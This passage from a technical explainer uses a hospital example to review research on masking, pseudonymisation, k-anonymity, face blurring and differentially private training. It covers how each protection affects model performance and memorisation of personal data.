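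*PASS* doesn't avoid the trade-off when the private and useful attributes are correlated. It would also put real patients' rows in a hospital's masked table, because the substitutes come from the training data. If Ruth Okafor's row is one of them, the table will contain it unchanged, possibly many times. The hospital would have to mask the substitutes first or use records it can safely disclose.

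*CLOAK* uses a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. It compresses a stretch of sensor readings, then generates a new version, steering towards the useful attribute and away from the private one. Hiding a different attribute takes little retraining, whereas older methods must retrain the whole obfuscator. On four sensor datasets and one face dataset, Yang and Ardakanian report up to 7.21% less utility loss and up to 5.76% less privacy loss than earlier methods.

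These gains are modest, and they assume an attacker who trains on public data and doesn't know whether the readings have been obfuscated. The probing attacker knows whether they have been and also has the obfuscator. Before a hospital relies on the developer's privacy score for any such tool, it should train a new attacker on the tool's output for patients whose HIV status it knows.

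## When predictive performance survives masking

If the hospital deletes the HIV column and the readmission model predicts as well as before, either HIV status did not help predict readmission or the medication column provides the same information. In the second case, the deletion does little to protect patients.

### What masking costs an ideal model

Log loss scores a prediction by the probability $p$ that the model gave to what actually happened. In bits it is $-\log_2 p$, so a model that gave the outcome a 50% chance loses 1 bit, and one that gave it a 25% chance loses 2. An ideal model always gives the true probability based on the columns it sees. Its average loss is then the uncertainty about the label that those columns leave, written $H$. If $Y$ is the label, $S$ the masked attribute and $X$ everything else, masking raises the loss by

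$$I(Y;S\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) - H(Y\mid X,S).$$

This is the conditional mutual information, the information that $S$ adds about the label for a model that already has $X$. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) proves that, apart from the choice of units, this is the only measure of the benefit of extra information that meets the natural requirement that processing the data can't increase the benefit. In the earlier example where deleting an attribute cut accuracy from 80% to 74%, the loss rises from 0.722 to 0.827 bits per person, an increase of 0.105 bits.

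The cost can be zero in two ways:

- **$S$ adds nothing about the label.** A patient number is like this. So is HIV status if it affects readmission only through the number of past admissions, which the model still sees.
- **$X$ already reveals $S$.** If all HIV-positive patients and nobody else had an HIV drug in the medication column, the model would lose nothing, but neither would an attacker who has that column.

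The information loss also can't exceed $H(S\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the attribute that remains when the other columns are known. A loss above zero therefore means that masking removed information the other columns don't contain. A loss of zero could have either of the two explanations above, and the hospital can tell them apart by training a classifier to predict HIV status from the remaining columns.

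Real models depart from this ideal. Deleting a useless column can improve a model by giving it less to overfit. Deleting a column that can be recovered from the rest of the data can hurt, because the model has to learn the connection from limited data. Masking also removes some information by accident, such as doses that a detector mistook for dates, so $S$ has to include everything that the masking changed.

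Masking can make a model's predicted probabilities worse, and so raise its log loss, without changing its accuracy. Suppose 10% of HIV-negative patients and 20% of HIV-positive patients are readmitted within 30 days, and the model has no other useful columns. It will predict "not readmitted" for everyone with or without the HIV column, so its accuracy stays the same. But without the column it will give every patient the same estimated risk, even though HIV-positive patients have twice the risk of the others.

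### Clinical notes with invented names

Some of the best evidence that masking can be harmless comes from Swedish hospital notes. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) studied BERT models, which have about 110 million parameters and classify text or label words in it. Developers pre-train these models on a large amount of unlabelled text and then fine-tune them on labelled examples of a task. This study masked the data for both stages, whereas earlier studies had masked it for only one.

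The researchers compared two models, both made by further training the same general Swedish model on about 2.8 billion words of notes from Karolinska University Hospital. One was trained on the real notes, and the other on a version in which software had replaced the identifiers it found with surrogates. The software typically replaced a woman's name with another woman's name and a Swedish town with another place in the same county, and it moved dates by a week or two.

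They then fine-tuned both models on five tasks, two of which concern how certain the doctor was of a diagnosis. They used either real notes or notes masked with one of two detectors, the stronger of which found 98% of surnames and 85% of health care units. For each of the 30 combinations of model, task and version of the notes, they split the data into ten parts and trained ten models, testing each on a different part. The table shows the average F1 scores of these 300 models.

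| Pre-training notes | Fine-tuning notes | Certainty, each mention | Clinical terms | Diagnosis codes | Certainty, whole note | Drug-induced diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real | real | 0.686 | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.186 |
| real | masked, weaker detector | 0.639 | 0.843 | 0.810 | 0.725 | 0.190 |
| real | masked, stronger detector | 0.668 | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.188 |
| masked | real | 0.696 | 0.861 | 0.835 | 0.726 | 0.188 |
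| masked | masked, weaker detector | 0.663 | 0.856 | 0.825 | 0.716 | 0.198 |
| masked | masked, stronger detector | 0.695 | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.733 | 0.205 |

Models that used masking at both stages and the stronger detector did slightly better on every task than models that used only real notes. This isn't very surprising, because none of the tasks depends on the patient's identity. Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that personal information makes up about 1.6% of such text, and an earlier finding that masking affected only about one in a hundred clinical terms.

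They compared the combinations using Mann–Whitney U tests, which check whether one set of ten scores tends to be higher than another. Of 150 tests, 126 showed no significant difference at the 5% level, but that proportion understates how often the combinations differed. Six combinations make only 15 pairs per task, or 75 in all, so the researchers evidently tested each pair in both directions, and at most one direction can be significant. That means 24 of the 75 pairs differed significantly, about three times as many as chance would produce.

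Most of these differences are not evidence against masking. Vakili and colleagues list 11 of them as possible wins for real data, but in eight of these the model that did better was the one pre-trained on masked notes, which was the better model overall. In the other three, masking the fine-tuning notes hurt the model pre-trained on real notes. These three involved different tasks, and none held for both detectors. Vakili and colleagues found no test in which masking at both stages was worse than masking at neither.

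A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that there is none. With the model pre-trained on masked notes, masking with the weaker detector lowered the score for the certainty of each mention from 0.696 to 0.663. The drop wasn't statistically significant because scores on masked notes varied a lot across parts of the data. The drug task was unlikely to reveal any harm from masking, since every model did badly on it. Only one model of each kind was pre-trained, so the apparent advantage of masked pre-training may be due to chance.

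The researchers also masked the notes they used to test the models. They mention two earlier experiments in which models trained on masked text were then applied to real text. In one, the F1 score fell from 0.862 to 0.728, and in the other, recall fell from 85% to 50%. Both models had to find personal information, so the masking had altered what they needed to learn.

### Chats in which the model needs personal details

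A model that drafts letters for patients has to handle names and dates correctly. Furukawa and Oprea tested how masking affects such a model. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a language model add turns in which an invented user makes requests, such as for nearby hospitals or an email to a doctor. The replies often contain the user's personal details. The researchers then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on these chats.

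Without masking, the model leaked some of the details. The attacker always knew the user's name, and in five of the six settings also had something more:

- demographic facts, such as age and profession
- a few keywords about the user's problem
- a summary of the problem in one or two sentences
- the general subject and format of the chats
- the chat itself with the personal details removed

The researchers' attack, COVA, keeps many partial guesses so that an unlikely first token doesn't rule out a correct answer. For cities and birth dates, it also lowers the rank of any guess that the model rates as likely even when the prompt doesn't mention the user. With only a name, the attacker's 50 best guesses included the right email address for 15.9% of users, compared with 7.9% using the model before fine-tuning. For cities, fine-tuning raised the figure from 11.1% to 15.7% with only a name, and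 from 8.0% to 22.6% with the redacted chat. The attack found under 3% of birth dates.

Furukawa and Oprea then masked the chats with Presidio, which replaced each item it detected with a placeholder naming its type, and fine-tuned the model again. They judged this defence by its detection errors and its effect on usefulness, and did not repeat the attack. BLEU in the table measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with a reference reply, and cosine similarity measures how close the two are in meaning.

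| Training chats | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Replies free of stray placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, real | 2.37 | 25.3 | 0.720 | 100% |
| Medical, masked | 2.47 | 24.9 | 0.716 | 64.3% |
| Legal, real | 2.25 | 27.9 | 0.746 | 100% |
| Legal, masked | 2.37 | 25.9 | 0.735 | 84.8% |

The last column covers only turns that required personal details. On the medical chats, more than a third of the replies to these turns contained a placeholder, so a patient might get an email signed "[PERSON]" despite having given the model her name. The other measures barely moved because they average over all the words of a reply, and most of those words have nothing to do with the patient's identity. But perplexity did rise in the court-case experiment, from 9 to 16, where the scrubber replaced 21 types of entity.

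Even 64.3% may be too high, because a reply with the wrong name in it still counts as free of placeholders. Presidio also made many errors when masking the training chats. Only 13% of what it masked as dates was personal, and the rest included medication quantities and ZIP codes. It left at least 38% of locations unmasked and often labelled clinics and law firms as people or dates. The fine-tuned model may have learned these mistakes.

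Consistent surrogates might work better here. If the same invented name appears in the user's request and in the reply, the model can learn to copy names from the request to the reply, as the models in OpenAI's email experiment learned to copy codes. Furukawa and Oprea did not test this.

### Masking the questions instead of the training data

A hospital might also mask notes before sending them to an existing model. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how this kind of masking affects performance. They masked the test questions and did no training, so their results don't show what happens to a model trained on masked data.

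The researchers gave five language models 6,210 questions from eleven standard benchmarks, with and without masking. Their software replaced each name, place or other entity with a numbered tag such as "LOC-1". Before scoring, they put the original values back into the answers. The table shows scores for three of the models on four of the benchmarks, with the score on the original questions first.

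| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| MUSR (reasoning in several steps) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| RGB (answering from supplied documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

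The number of masked entities doesn't explain these differences. MUSR questions contained 67 entities on average and RGB questions 79, yet only RGB scores fell sharply. In MUSR, a model can probably follow who did what from the tags alone, whereas RGB questions require facts about particular people and places. Deußer and colleagues suggest that hiding names sometimes helps on TruthfulQA because a familiar name can trigger a false belief.

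They also conclude that more capable models lose more performance, because Qwen2.5 72B lost 6.9 points on average and Teuken-7B, the weakest model, lost only 2.3. But Teuken-7B's original score was much lower, so the relative losses were closer, at about 10% for Qwen2.5 72B and 8% for Teuken-7B.

Some of the damage came from masking words that didn't identify anyone. In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location tags, which made it impossible to identify the right answer. In a medical question, it replaced three of the four possible answers, all classes of protein, with product tags. The model happened to guess correctly, so the score for that question went up.

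Performance depended heavily on what replaced the masked entities. On MUSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered tags, 0.58 with labels that gave only the type of entity, and 0.52 when a single marker replaced every entity. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

### Tables with coarser values

Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues (2021), in *k-Anonymity in Practice*, made four datasets k-anonymous using four algorithms, for values of $k$ from 2 to 100, and trained four kinds of classifier on each version. Performance generally fell as $k$ rose, but the size of the drop varied widely. On census data, where the task was to predict income, three of the four algorithms caused only a slight loss even at $k = 100$.

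The losses often came as sudden drops when an algorithm had erased a useful column completely:

- With the fourth algorithm on the census data, the sharpest drop came at $k = 85$, when marital status disappeared. One classifier then did no better than always guessing the most common income group.
- On Californian housing data, scores fell by up to 17% between $k = 78$ and $k = 79$, when the latitude column disappeared.
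- On mammography data, a severe drop came at $k = 59$. The algorithm had kept more detail about the patient's age but lost the shape of the mass, which helps to distinguish malignant from benign.

There are usually several ways to reach the same $k$, so the hospital should choose one that leaves the most predictive columns unchanged. But a column's own correlation with the label doesn't reliably show how predictive it is. Education correlated only weakly with income, yet erasing it caused a significant drop in predictive performance.

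How the hospital encodes the coarser values also matters. Slijepčević and colleagues at first treated each age band as a separate category, which lost the information that 50–59 comes before 60–69. Performance was then worst at low $k$, where there were many bands. Replacing each band with its average age solved the problem.

They used only the quasi-identifiers as features, so a model that also had useful unmasked columns would probably lose less accuracy. They also made the test records k-anonymous, so the results don't cover a model that trains on age bands and then receives exact ages. Coarser data can occasionally help. *Energy cost and machine learning accuracy impact of k-anonymisation and synthetic data* (2023) mentions a study in which a nearest-neighbour classifier did better on k-anonymous data than on the original for some values of $k$.

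A small average loss can also conceal a large loss for a minority. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, trained classifiers on three datasets before and after applying k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity or t-closeness. They then compared results by gender and by race. One of their measures is the difference in true positive rates:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0),$$

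where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A$ is the group. For the readmission model, this could be the share of readmitted women whom the model flags minus the share of readmitted men.

Masking worsened such measures by up to four orders of magnitude. The size of the final gap matters more than this ratio, since a gap that grows from 0.00001 to 0.1 has grown by four orders of magnitude. One likely cause of the worsening is that k-anonymity software often deletes unusual rows, and small groups may have more of them. In this study the software could delete up to 20% of the rows. However, the models treated similar people more alike after masking, largely because masking had made their records more alike.

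### Images with blurred faces

ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs for training image classifiers. Only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people, but Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found faces in 17% of the pictures by running a face detector and paying people to correct its errors. They trained 15 kinds of neural network on the original pictures, on pictures with blurred faces and on pictures with grey boxes over the faces, using three random seeds for each combination.

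Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as right if the correct category is among the model's five best guesses. It averaged 89.1% on the original pictures, 88.6% with blurring and 88.4% with grey boxes. The researchers masked the test pictures in the same way as the training pictures. Networks trained on masked pictures were also about as good a starting point for other tasks, such as recognising scenes and detecting objects, as networks trained on the originals. One detector scored 79.4, 79.3 and 79.4, in the same order.

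The losses were much larger for objects that people hold or wear near the face. Blurring cut top-5 accuracy by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. For these objects, the blurred area contains information about the label.

Other changes in accuracy were misleading. When only the model's first guess counted, accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although few of those pictures contain a human face. The breeds look so alike that the choice between them is almost arbitrary, and the models trained on blurred pictures happened to choose huskies more often. The effect disappeared when the model was allowed five guesses. A hospital that checks hundreds of diagnoses separately should expect a few misleading changes like this.

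A later study, *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023), likewise found that masking faces had little or no effect on models that outline objects in driving footage. But blurring or covering faces severely harmed models that locate points on the human body when they were trained on a dataset with more prominent faces. Replacing the real faces with realistic artificial ones reduced the harm considerably. Blurring or covering whole bodies did severe harm on every dataset, and realistic replacements again helped.

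*Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) provides a stricter test, because it trained detectors for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on masked images and tested them on the originals. It found no statistically significant loss in performance. Training and test data therefore don't always have to match, at least when the masked part hardly matters to the task.

These results don't show that blurring hides a person's identity. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), a neural network choosing among 40 people correctly identified faces blurred with YouTube's tool more than half the time. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also point out that height and clothing can reveal who someone is.

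### Fitting the masking to the task

The hospital should first ask whether the model needs the sensitive value itself or only its role in the sentence. A model that predicts readmission doesn't need Ruth Okafor's name. A model that writes her discharge letter has to put her name in the right place, but it can do that without having learned her name in training.

For letters, the hospital can make placeholders useful by masking notes the same way in training and in use. Software replaces the details in a new note with numbered placeholders, the model writes a letter using them, and the software puts the real values back. It is therefore correct for the model to output a letter containing "[NAME_1]". However, the detector then has to run on every new note, and each mistake it makes can affect a patient's letter.

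If the model will be used on real notes, natural-looking replacements, or surrogates, are usually safer for performance. Vakili and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons of masking methods, one on eight general language tasks and one on Swedish clinical notes. Surrogates did the least harm in both, and deleting every sentence that contained an identifier did more harm on the clinical notes. Surrogates can still hurt performance on a task that depends on the original values, such as predicting the time between visits when each date has been shifted by a different amount.

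The hospital also has to know what else the detector removes. In the Swedish comparison, pushing for higher recall eventually hurt the models because more ordinary words were lost. Even a detector with excellent precision on names may remove a third of the doses. Reviewers who already check a sample of notes for missed names can also count the drugs, doses and findings masked by mistake.

### How to test for a loss

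The fairest comparison trains two models that differ only in the masking. They should use the same patients, the same division into training and test data, the same settings and the same random seed. If the hospital tunes the settings, it should put equal effort into both. It can then test each model on both kinds of input, because the four results answer different questions:

| | Tested on real inputs | Tested on masked inputs |
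|---|---|---|
| **Trained on real data** | the baseline | the cost of masking only what users send, as Deußer and colleagues measured |
| **Trained on masked data** | performance if users send real data, as in *Zenseact Open Dataset* | performance if everything is masked, as Vakili and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured |

If masking causes a loss in performance, the hospital can help explain it by training a third model on notes in which people have corrected the detector's mistakes. If the loss disappears, the hospital needs a better detector. If it remains, either the task depends on the masked values or the replacements are unsuitable.

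Performance measures should fit the model's purpose. The readmission model should be judged on log loss and the share of readmitted patients it flags, as well as accuracy. Letters should be judged on the share that have the right name, drug and dose and no stray placeholders. Perplexity alone would not have shown most of the damage in the medical chats.

**Seeds and margin.** Two training runs on identical data give slightly different models, so the hospital should repeat each comparison with several seeds. Before it sees any results, it should also decide how large a loss it would accept. Suppose it accepts a loss of up to 0.01 in F1. For each seed it subtracts the masked model's score from the real model's. With $n$ seeds, an average difference $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the masking passes if

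$$\bar{d} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} < 0.01,$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is 2.13 for five seeds and 95% confidence. If the five differences are 0.004, 0.009, −0.002, 0.006 and 0.003, the average is 0.004 and $s$ is about 0.004. The left side is then 0.008, so the masking passes.

With the same average but $s = 0.02$, an ordinary significance test would still show no significant difference between the models. But the left side would be 0.023, so the hospital couldn't rule out a loss of more than twice what it accepts. The Swedish results include a similar case, in which the fall from 0.696 to 0.663 is compatible with a true loss of about 0.06, based on the published averages and standard deviations.

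This formula is a one-sided equivalence test, because the hospital doesn't mind if masking improves the model. It accounts for chance in training but not in the choice of test patients. The hospital can account for that too by drawing many random samples of the test patients, with replacement, and recalculating the difference between the two models on each sample.

The hospital should set a separate margin for each group that could suffer, because the overall average can hide a large loss in a small group. If 200 of 10,000 patients are HIV-positive and the model's accuracy for them falls from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. Accuracy is also harder to measure in small groups. With 40 HIV-positive patients in the test data, an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. The hospital may need to combine several years of records to estimate the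 effect on these patients, and should report it as unknown until then.

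## Combining masking with differentially private training and other protections

Even when a hospital masks its notes carefully, the detector misses some names, and an attacker can still test whether a particular patient's note was in the training data. Training with DP-SGD reduces both risks, but it usually lowers predictive performance more than masking does.

### How DP-SGD works

Each update of the model has five steps:

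1. Pick each record for the batch independently, with a fixed probability $q$.
2. Calculate the gradient $g_i$ of each picked record separately.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a limit $C$:

$$\bar{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right).$$

4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise, and divide by the expected batch size $B$:

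$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

5. Use $\tilde{g}$ to adjust the parameters, as in ordinary training.

Ruth Okafor's note can shift the sum in step 4 by at most $C$. The noise partly hides this shift, and because the batch is random, an attacker doesn't know whether her note was in it. Each update still reveals a little, and the amounts add up. Software called a privacy accountant calculates the total $\varepsilon$ from $q$, $\sigma$, the number of updates and the chosen $\delta$. Developers usually choose $\varepsilon$ first and use the software to find $\sigma$. Kapelinski and Kreutz fine-tuned models on 3,200 records with $q = 0.01$ and 300 updates. They needed $\sigma = 0.547$ for $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\sigma = 0.885$ for $\varepsilon = 2$.

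Large batches make DP-SGD much less harmful, because the same amount of noise is averaged over more records. With about 32 records per batch and $C = 1$, the noise in Kapelinski and Kreutz's average gradient had a standard deviation of 0.028 at $\varepsilon = 2$. Google trained its language model VaultGemma to the same $\varepsilon$ with about 518,000 text sequences per batch. This made the noise over 20,000 times smaller, but a hospital with a few thousand notes can't use batches that large.

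DP-SGD software can also fail on some models, whereas masking works the same way with any model. Kapelinski and Kreutz had to exclude models that process images as well as text because their DP-SGD library stopped with an error when the image part received no gradient.

### What repetition does to the guarantee

DP-SGD doesn't need a list of sensitive values. It limits the influence of a surname that the detector missed, of a phrase such as "retired ferry pilot", and of the note as a whole. But the limit applies to each record separately. If many records contain the same fact, their gradients push the model in the same direction, and together they can outweigh the noise. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially hasn't learned a fact that occurred in one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurred in many. Correct masking protects repeated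 facts by removing them from every record in which they appear.

VaultGemma's developers prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tried a harder test, using sequences that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without differential privacy on a similar recipe. One of the completions was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which can't be guessed. The test doesn't show that five copies are enough for memorization, though, since text that recurs in the Pile may occur far more often on the web.

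In small fine-tuning runs, the noise added by differentially private training can prevent leakage of even heavily repeated values. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, with between 1 and 50 copies of each. After ordinary training, Llama 3.2 1B leaked 16% of the values with five copies and 95% of those with 20. Gemma 3 1B leaked 8% of the values with 20 copies and 62% of those with 50. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5$, none of the models leaked any value in 9,600 attempts.

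The guarantee doesn't explain that result, because for a value with 50 copies it weakens to $\varepsilon = 250$, which is too weak to rule out leakage. The models trained with DP-SGD also learned their intended tasks much less well, so they may have leaked nothing partly because they had learned little.

### Pseudonyms and DP-SGD in one experiment

Kapelinski and Kreutz tested masking and DP-SGD on the same strings planted in security-scan records, which list the machines and addresses in an organisation's network and would help an intruder. They modelled 3,000 synthetic records on 70,951 confidential ones from the security team of Brazil's academic network, then planted ten copies each of 20 invented identifiers, such as internet addresses and machine names.

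Researchers fine-tuned four language models with one to three billion parameters. They trained each model with four methods, both with and without keyed pseudonyms, and used three random seeds for each combination. This produced 96 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged.

To measure memorisation, they made 100 variants of each planted string, such as other addresses in the same part of the network. They ranked all 101 strings by how well the model predicted them and calculated the planted string's exposure as $\log_2 101 - \log_2(\text{rank})$.

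A string that ranks first has an exposure of 6.66 bits, and one in the middle has about 1 bit, which Kapelinski and Kreutz treat as the level expected by chance. That is slightly too low for an average over many strings, because a few high ranks pull the average up. Purely random ranks give an average of about 1.4 bits.

The table shows average exposure after ordinary training. In the last two columns, the training records contained pseudonyms.

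| Model | Original, raw records | Original, masked records | Pseudonym, masked records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.39 | 1.31 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.36 | 2.60 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.87 | 2.16 | 0.99 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 3.60 | 1.40 | 1.55 |

Pseudonyms cut the exposure of the original identifiers by 40% to 61%. These percentages understate the benefit, because the models trained on masked records never saw the originals and so could not have memorised them. Of these models, Gemma and VaultGemma scored near chance. Qwen and Llama scored higher, presumably because they already assigned the planted strings a higher probability than the variants. Exposure therefore measures prior likelihood as well as memorisation. A tester can separate the two by also measuring exposure before fine-tuning, or avoid the problem by choosing the planted string at random from the same pool as its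 variants.

The pseudonyms stayed between 0.88 and 1.63 bits under every training method, which is reassuring for a hospital worried about a model memorising patient codes. But each code occurred only ten times in the data, so the result may not hold for a patient with a long illness, who might have hundreds of notes.

The experiment provides almost no evidence on whether pseudonyms preserve performance, because the models couldn't do the task even with real identifiers. Kapelinski and Kreutz asked them to sort vulnerabilities into four grades of severity, and every adapter had an F1 score between 0.19 and 0.28. The best accuracy was 30%, below the 33% that always answering "medium" would have achieved.

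### Why comparisons need matched training

Kapelinski and Kreutz's other main result is about the credit given to DP-SGD for reducing memorisation. The next table shows exposure for models trained on raw records. Its averages differ slightly from those above because the researchers weighted the strings differently.

| Training method | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
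| Ordinary training | 3.49 | 4.48 | 4.98 | 3.60 |
| Protected set-up without DP-SGD | 1.38 | 2.83 | 3.20 | 1.24 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 1.54 | 2.60 | 2.68 | 1.26 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 1.50 | 2.51 | 2.92 | 1.45 |

The protected set-up used batches of 32 records instead of 4 and stored each of the original model's weights in 4 bits, as developers often do to fit DP-SGD into limited memory. Even without clipping or noise, it produced most of the reduction, and adding DP-SGD made no statistically significant difference. Without the results for the protected set-up, a reader would have credited DP-SGD with the whole reduction.

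The larger batches meant about 300 updates instead of 2,400. When Kapelinski and Kreutz stopped ordinary training after 300 updates, this alone reproduced 66% to 132% of the reduction, and 100% on average.

Besides changing the number of updates, that control reduced the model's exposures to each planted string from 30 to about four, because 300 updates with batches of four cover only 1,200 records. A second control used batches of 32 without the 4-bit weights and kept all 30 exposures. It reproduced at least 93% of the reduction in three of the models, which supports the original explanation, though in VaultGemma the 4-bit weights mattered more.

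A fair comparison should therefore keep the batch size, the number of updates and the number of passes through the data the same. Noor and colleagues did this, and their ordinary models still leaked heavily, so DP-SGD made a large difference. Clipping without noise, which they also tested, is not a dependable substitute for DP-SGD. At 20 copies, it reduced extraction from Llama from 95% to 39%, but at 50 copies every value was extracted. For Gemma 3, it raised extraction at 50 copies from 62% to 83%.

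### Removing duplicates

Because repeated text is easier to extract, developers often remove duplicates before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) cites a finding that models trained on deduplicated text reproduce about a tenth as much of their training data. But deduplication still leaves one copy of everything, and *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that this is not enough to protect passwords or medical records.

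Near-copies also contribute to memorisation, at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies, according to an estimate cited in *Merlin* (2026). Clinical notes contain many near-copies because they include pasted passages. A hospital that uses placeholders should mask before deduplicating, because masking makes standard letters that differ only in the patient's name identical and therefore easy to find.

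Replacing repeats of personal details can work better than deleting them. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 10,000 Enron emails, in which one address appeared 879 times. In one version of the data, they dropped email headers with repeated addresses. In another, they kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced the others with random, similar-looking ones.

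| Training data | Addresses extracted | Perplexity on other Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.308% | 6.43 |
| Repeated headers removed | 0.084% | 7.96 |
| Repeats replaced | 0.049% | 6.80 |

Joshi and Smith report that, on average, removal reduced extraction by 69% and replacement reduced it by 81%. Removal raised perplexity by 24%, probably in part because the test emails still had headers that were missing from the training emails. On unrelated text, removal did better than replacement. The attack used greedy decoding, which is weaker than sampling. Every address remained in the data once, so full masking would be safer.

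### What differentially private training costs

Google built VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, to find out how well a model can perform when its entire pre-training is differentially private. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), compares it with two models trained without differential privacy. The table shows three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
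|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna describe VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 partly because it uses the older Gemma 2 design and training data, not only because of its private training.

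VaultGemma's guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately, so $\varepsilon$ could reach 14 for a document sampled seven times, even if it fits in one sequence. The guarantee also doesn't cover data added later, so a hospital that starts from VaultGemma still has to protect its own notes. After ordinary fine-tuning by Noor and colleagues, the model leaked 46% of the planted values that had 50 copies.

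Applying DP-SGD only during fine-tuning is cheaper, but the loss can still be large. These are the accuracies that Noor and colleagues measured on two tasks, first with ordinary training and then with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5$:

| Model | Identifying a news story's topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% → 78% | 79% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% → 83% | 87% → 74% |
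| Gemma 3 1B | 90% → 75% | 75% → 58% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 89% → 48% | 54% → 32% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the first task and 33% on the second. The losses are probably larger than necessary because Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and batches of 64 throughout to keep the comparison matched. A team that wanted the best private model would tune the settings and use much larger batches. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), a study of medical dialogue, ordinary fine-tuning reduced perplexity from 37.3 to 20.0, and differentially private training reduced it to between 24.3 and 25.3. A measure of overlap with reference answers did not differ significantly between ordinary fine-tuning and the strongest differentially private version.

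Measures such as perplexity can miss a loss of factual accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products newer than its original training data, and then asked it to write about those subjects. About 38% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 34% after differentially private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 16$, 32% at $\varepsilon = 8$, and 33% before fine-tuning. On a related set of science articles, the differentially private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but were less accurate.

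In another test, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, the model failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. This failure to learn would protect Ruth Okafor's diagnosis, but it would also keep a support chatbot from learning the returns policy.

### A hospital releasing a diagnosis coder

Suppose the hospital wants to give other hospitals a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes, and it trained the model on notes from its HIV clinic. Membership inference is the attack that matters most here because it would reveal a patient's diagnosis.

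The hospital replaces the names, places and numbers of patients and their relatives with surrogates. It shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount and generalises unusual occupations. It keeps the drugs and findings because the coder needs them. This masking does little against membership inference, so the hospital also uses DP-SGD, counts all of a patient's notes as one record, and trains only an adapter.

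Choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult. If $\delta$ is negligible, differential privacy limits the attacker's advantage to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

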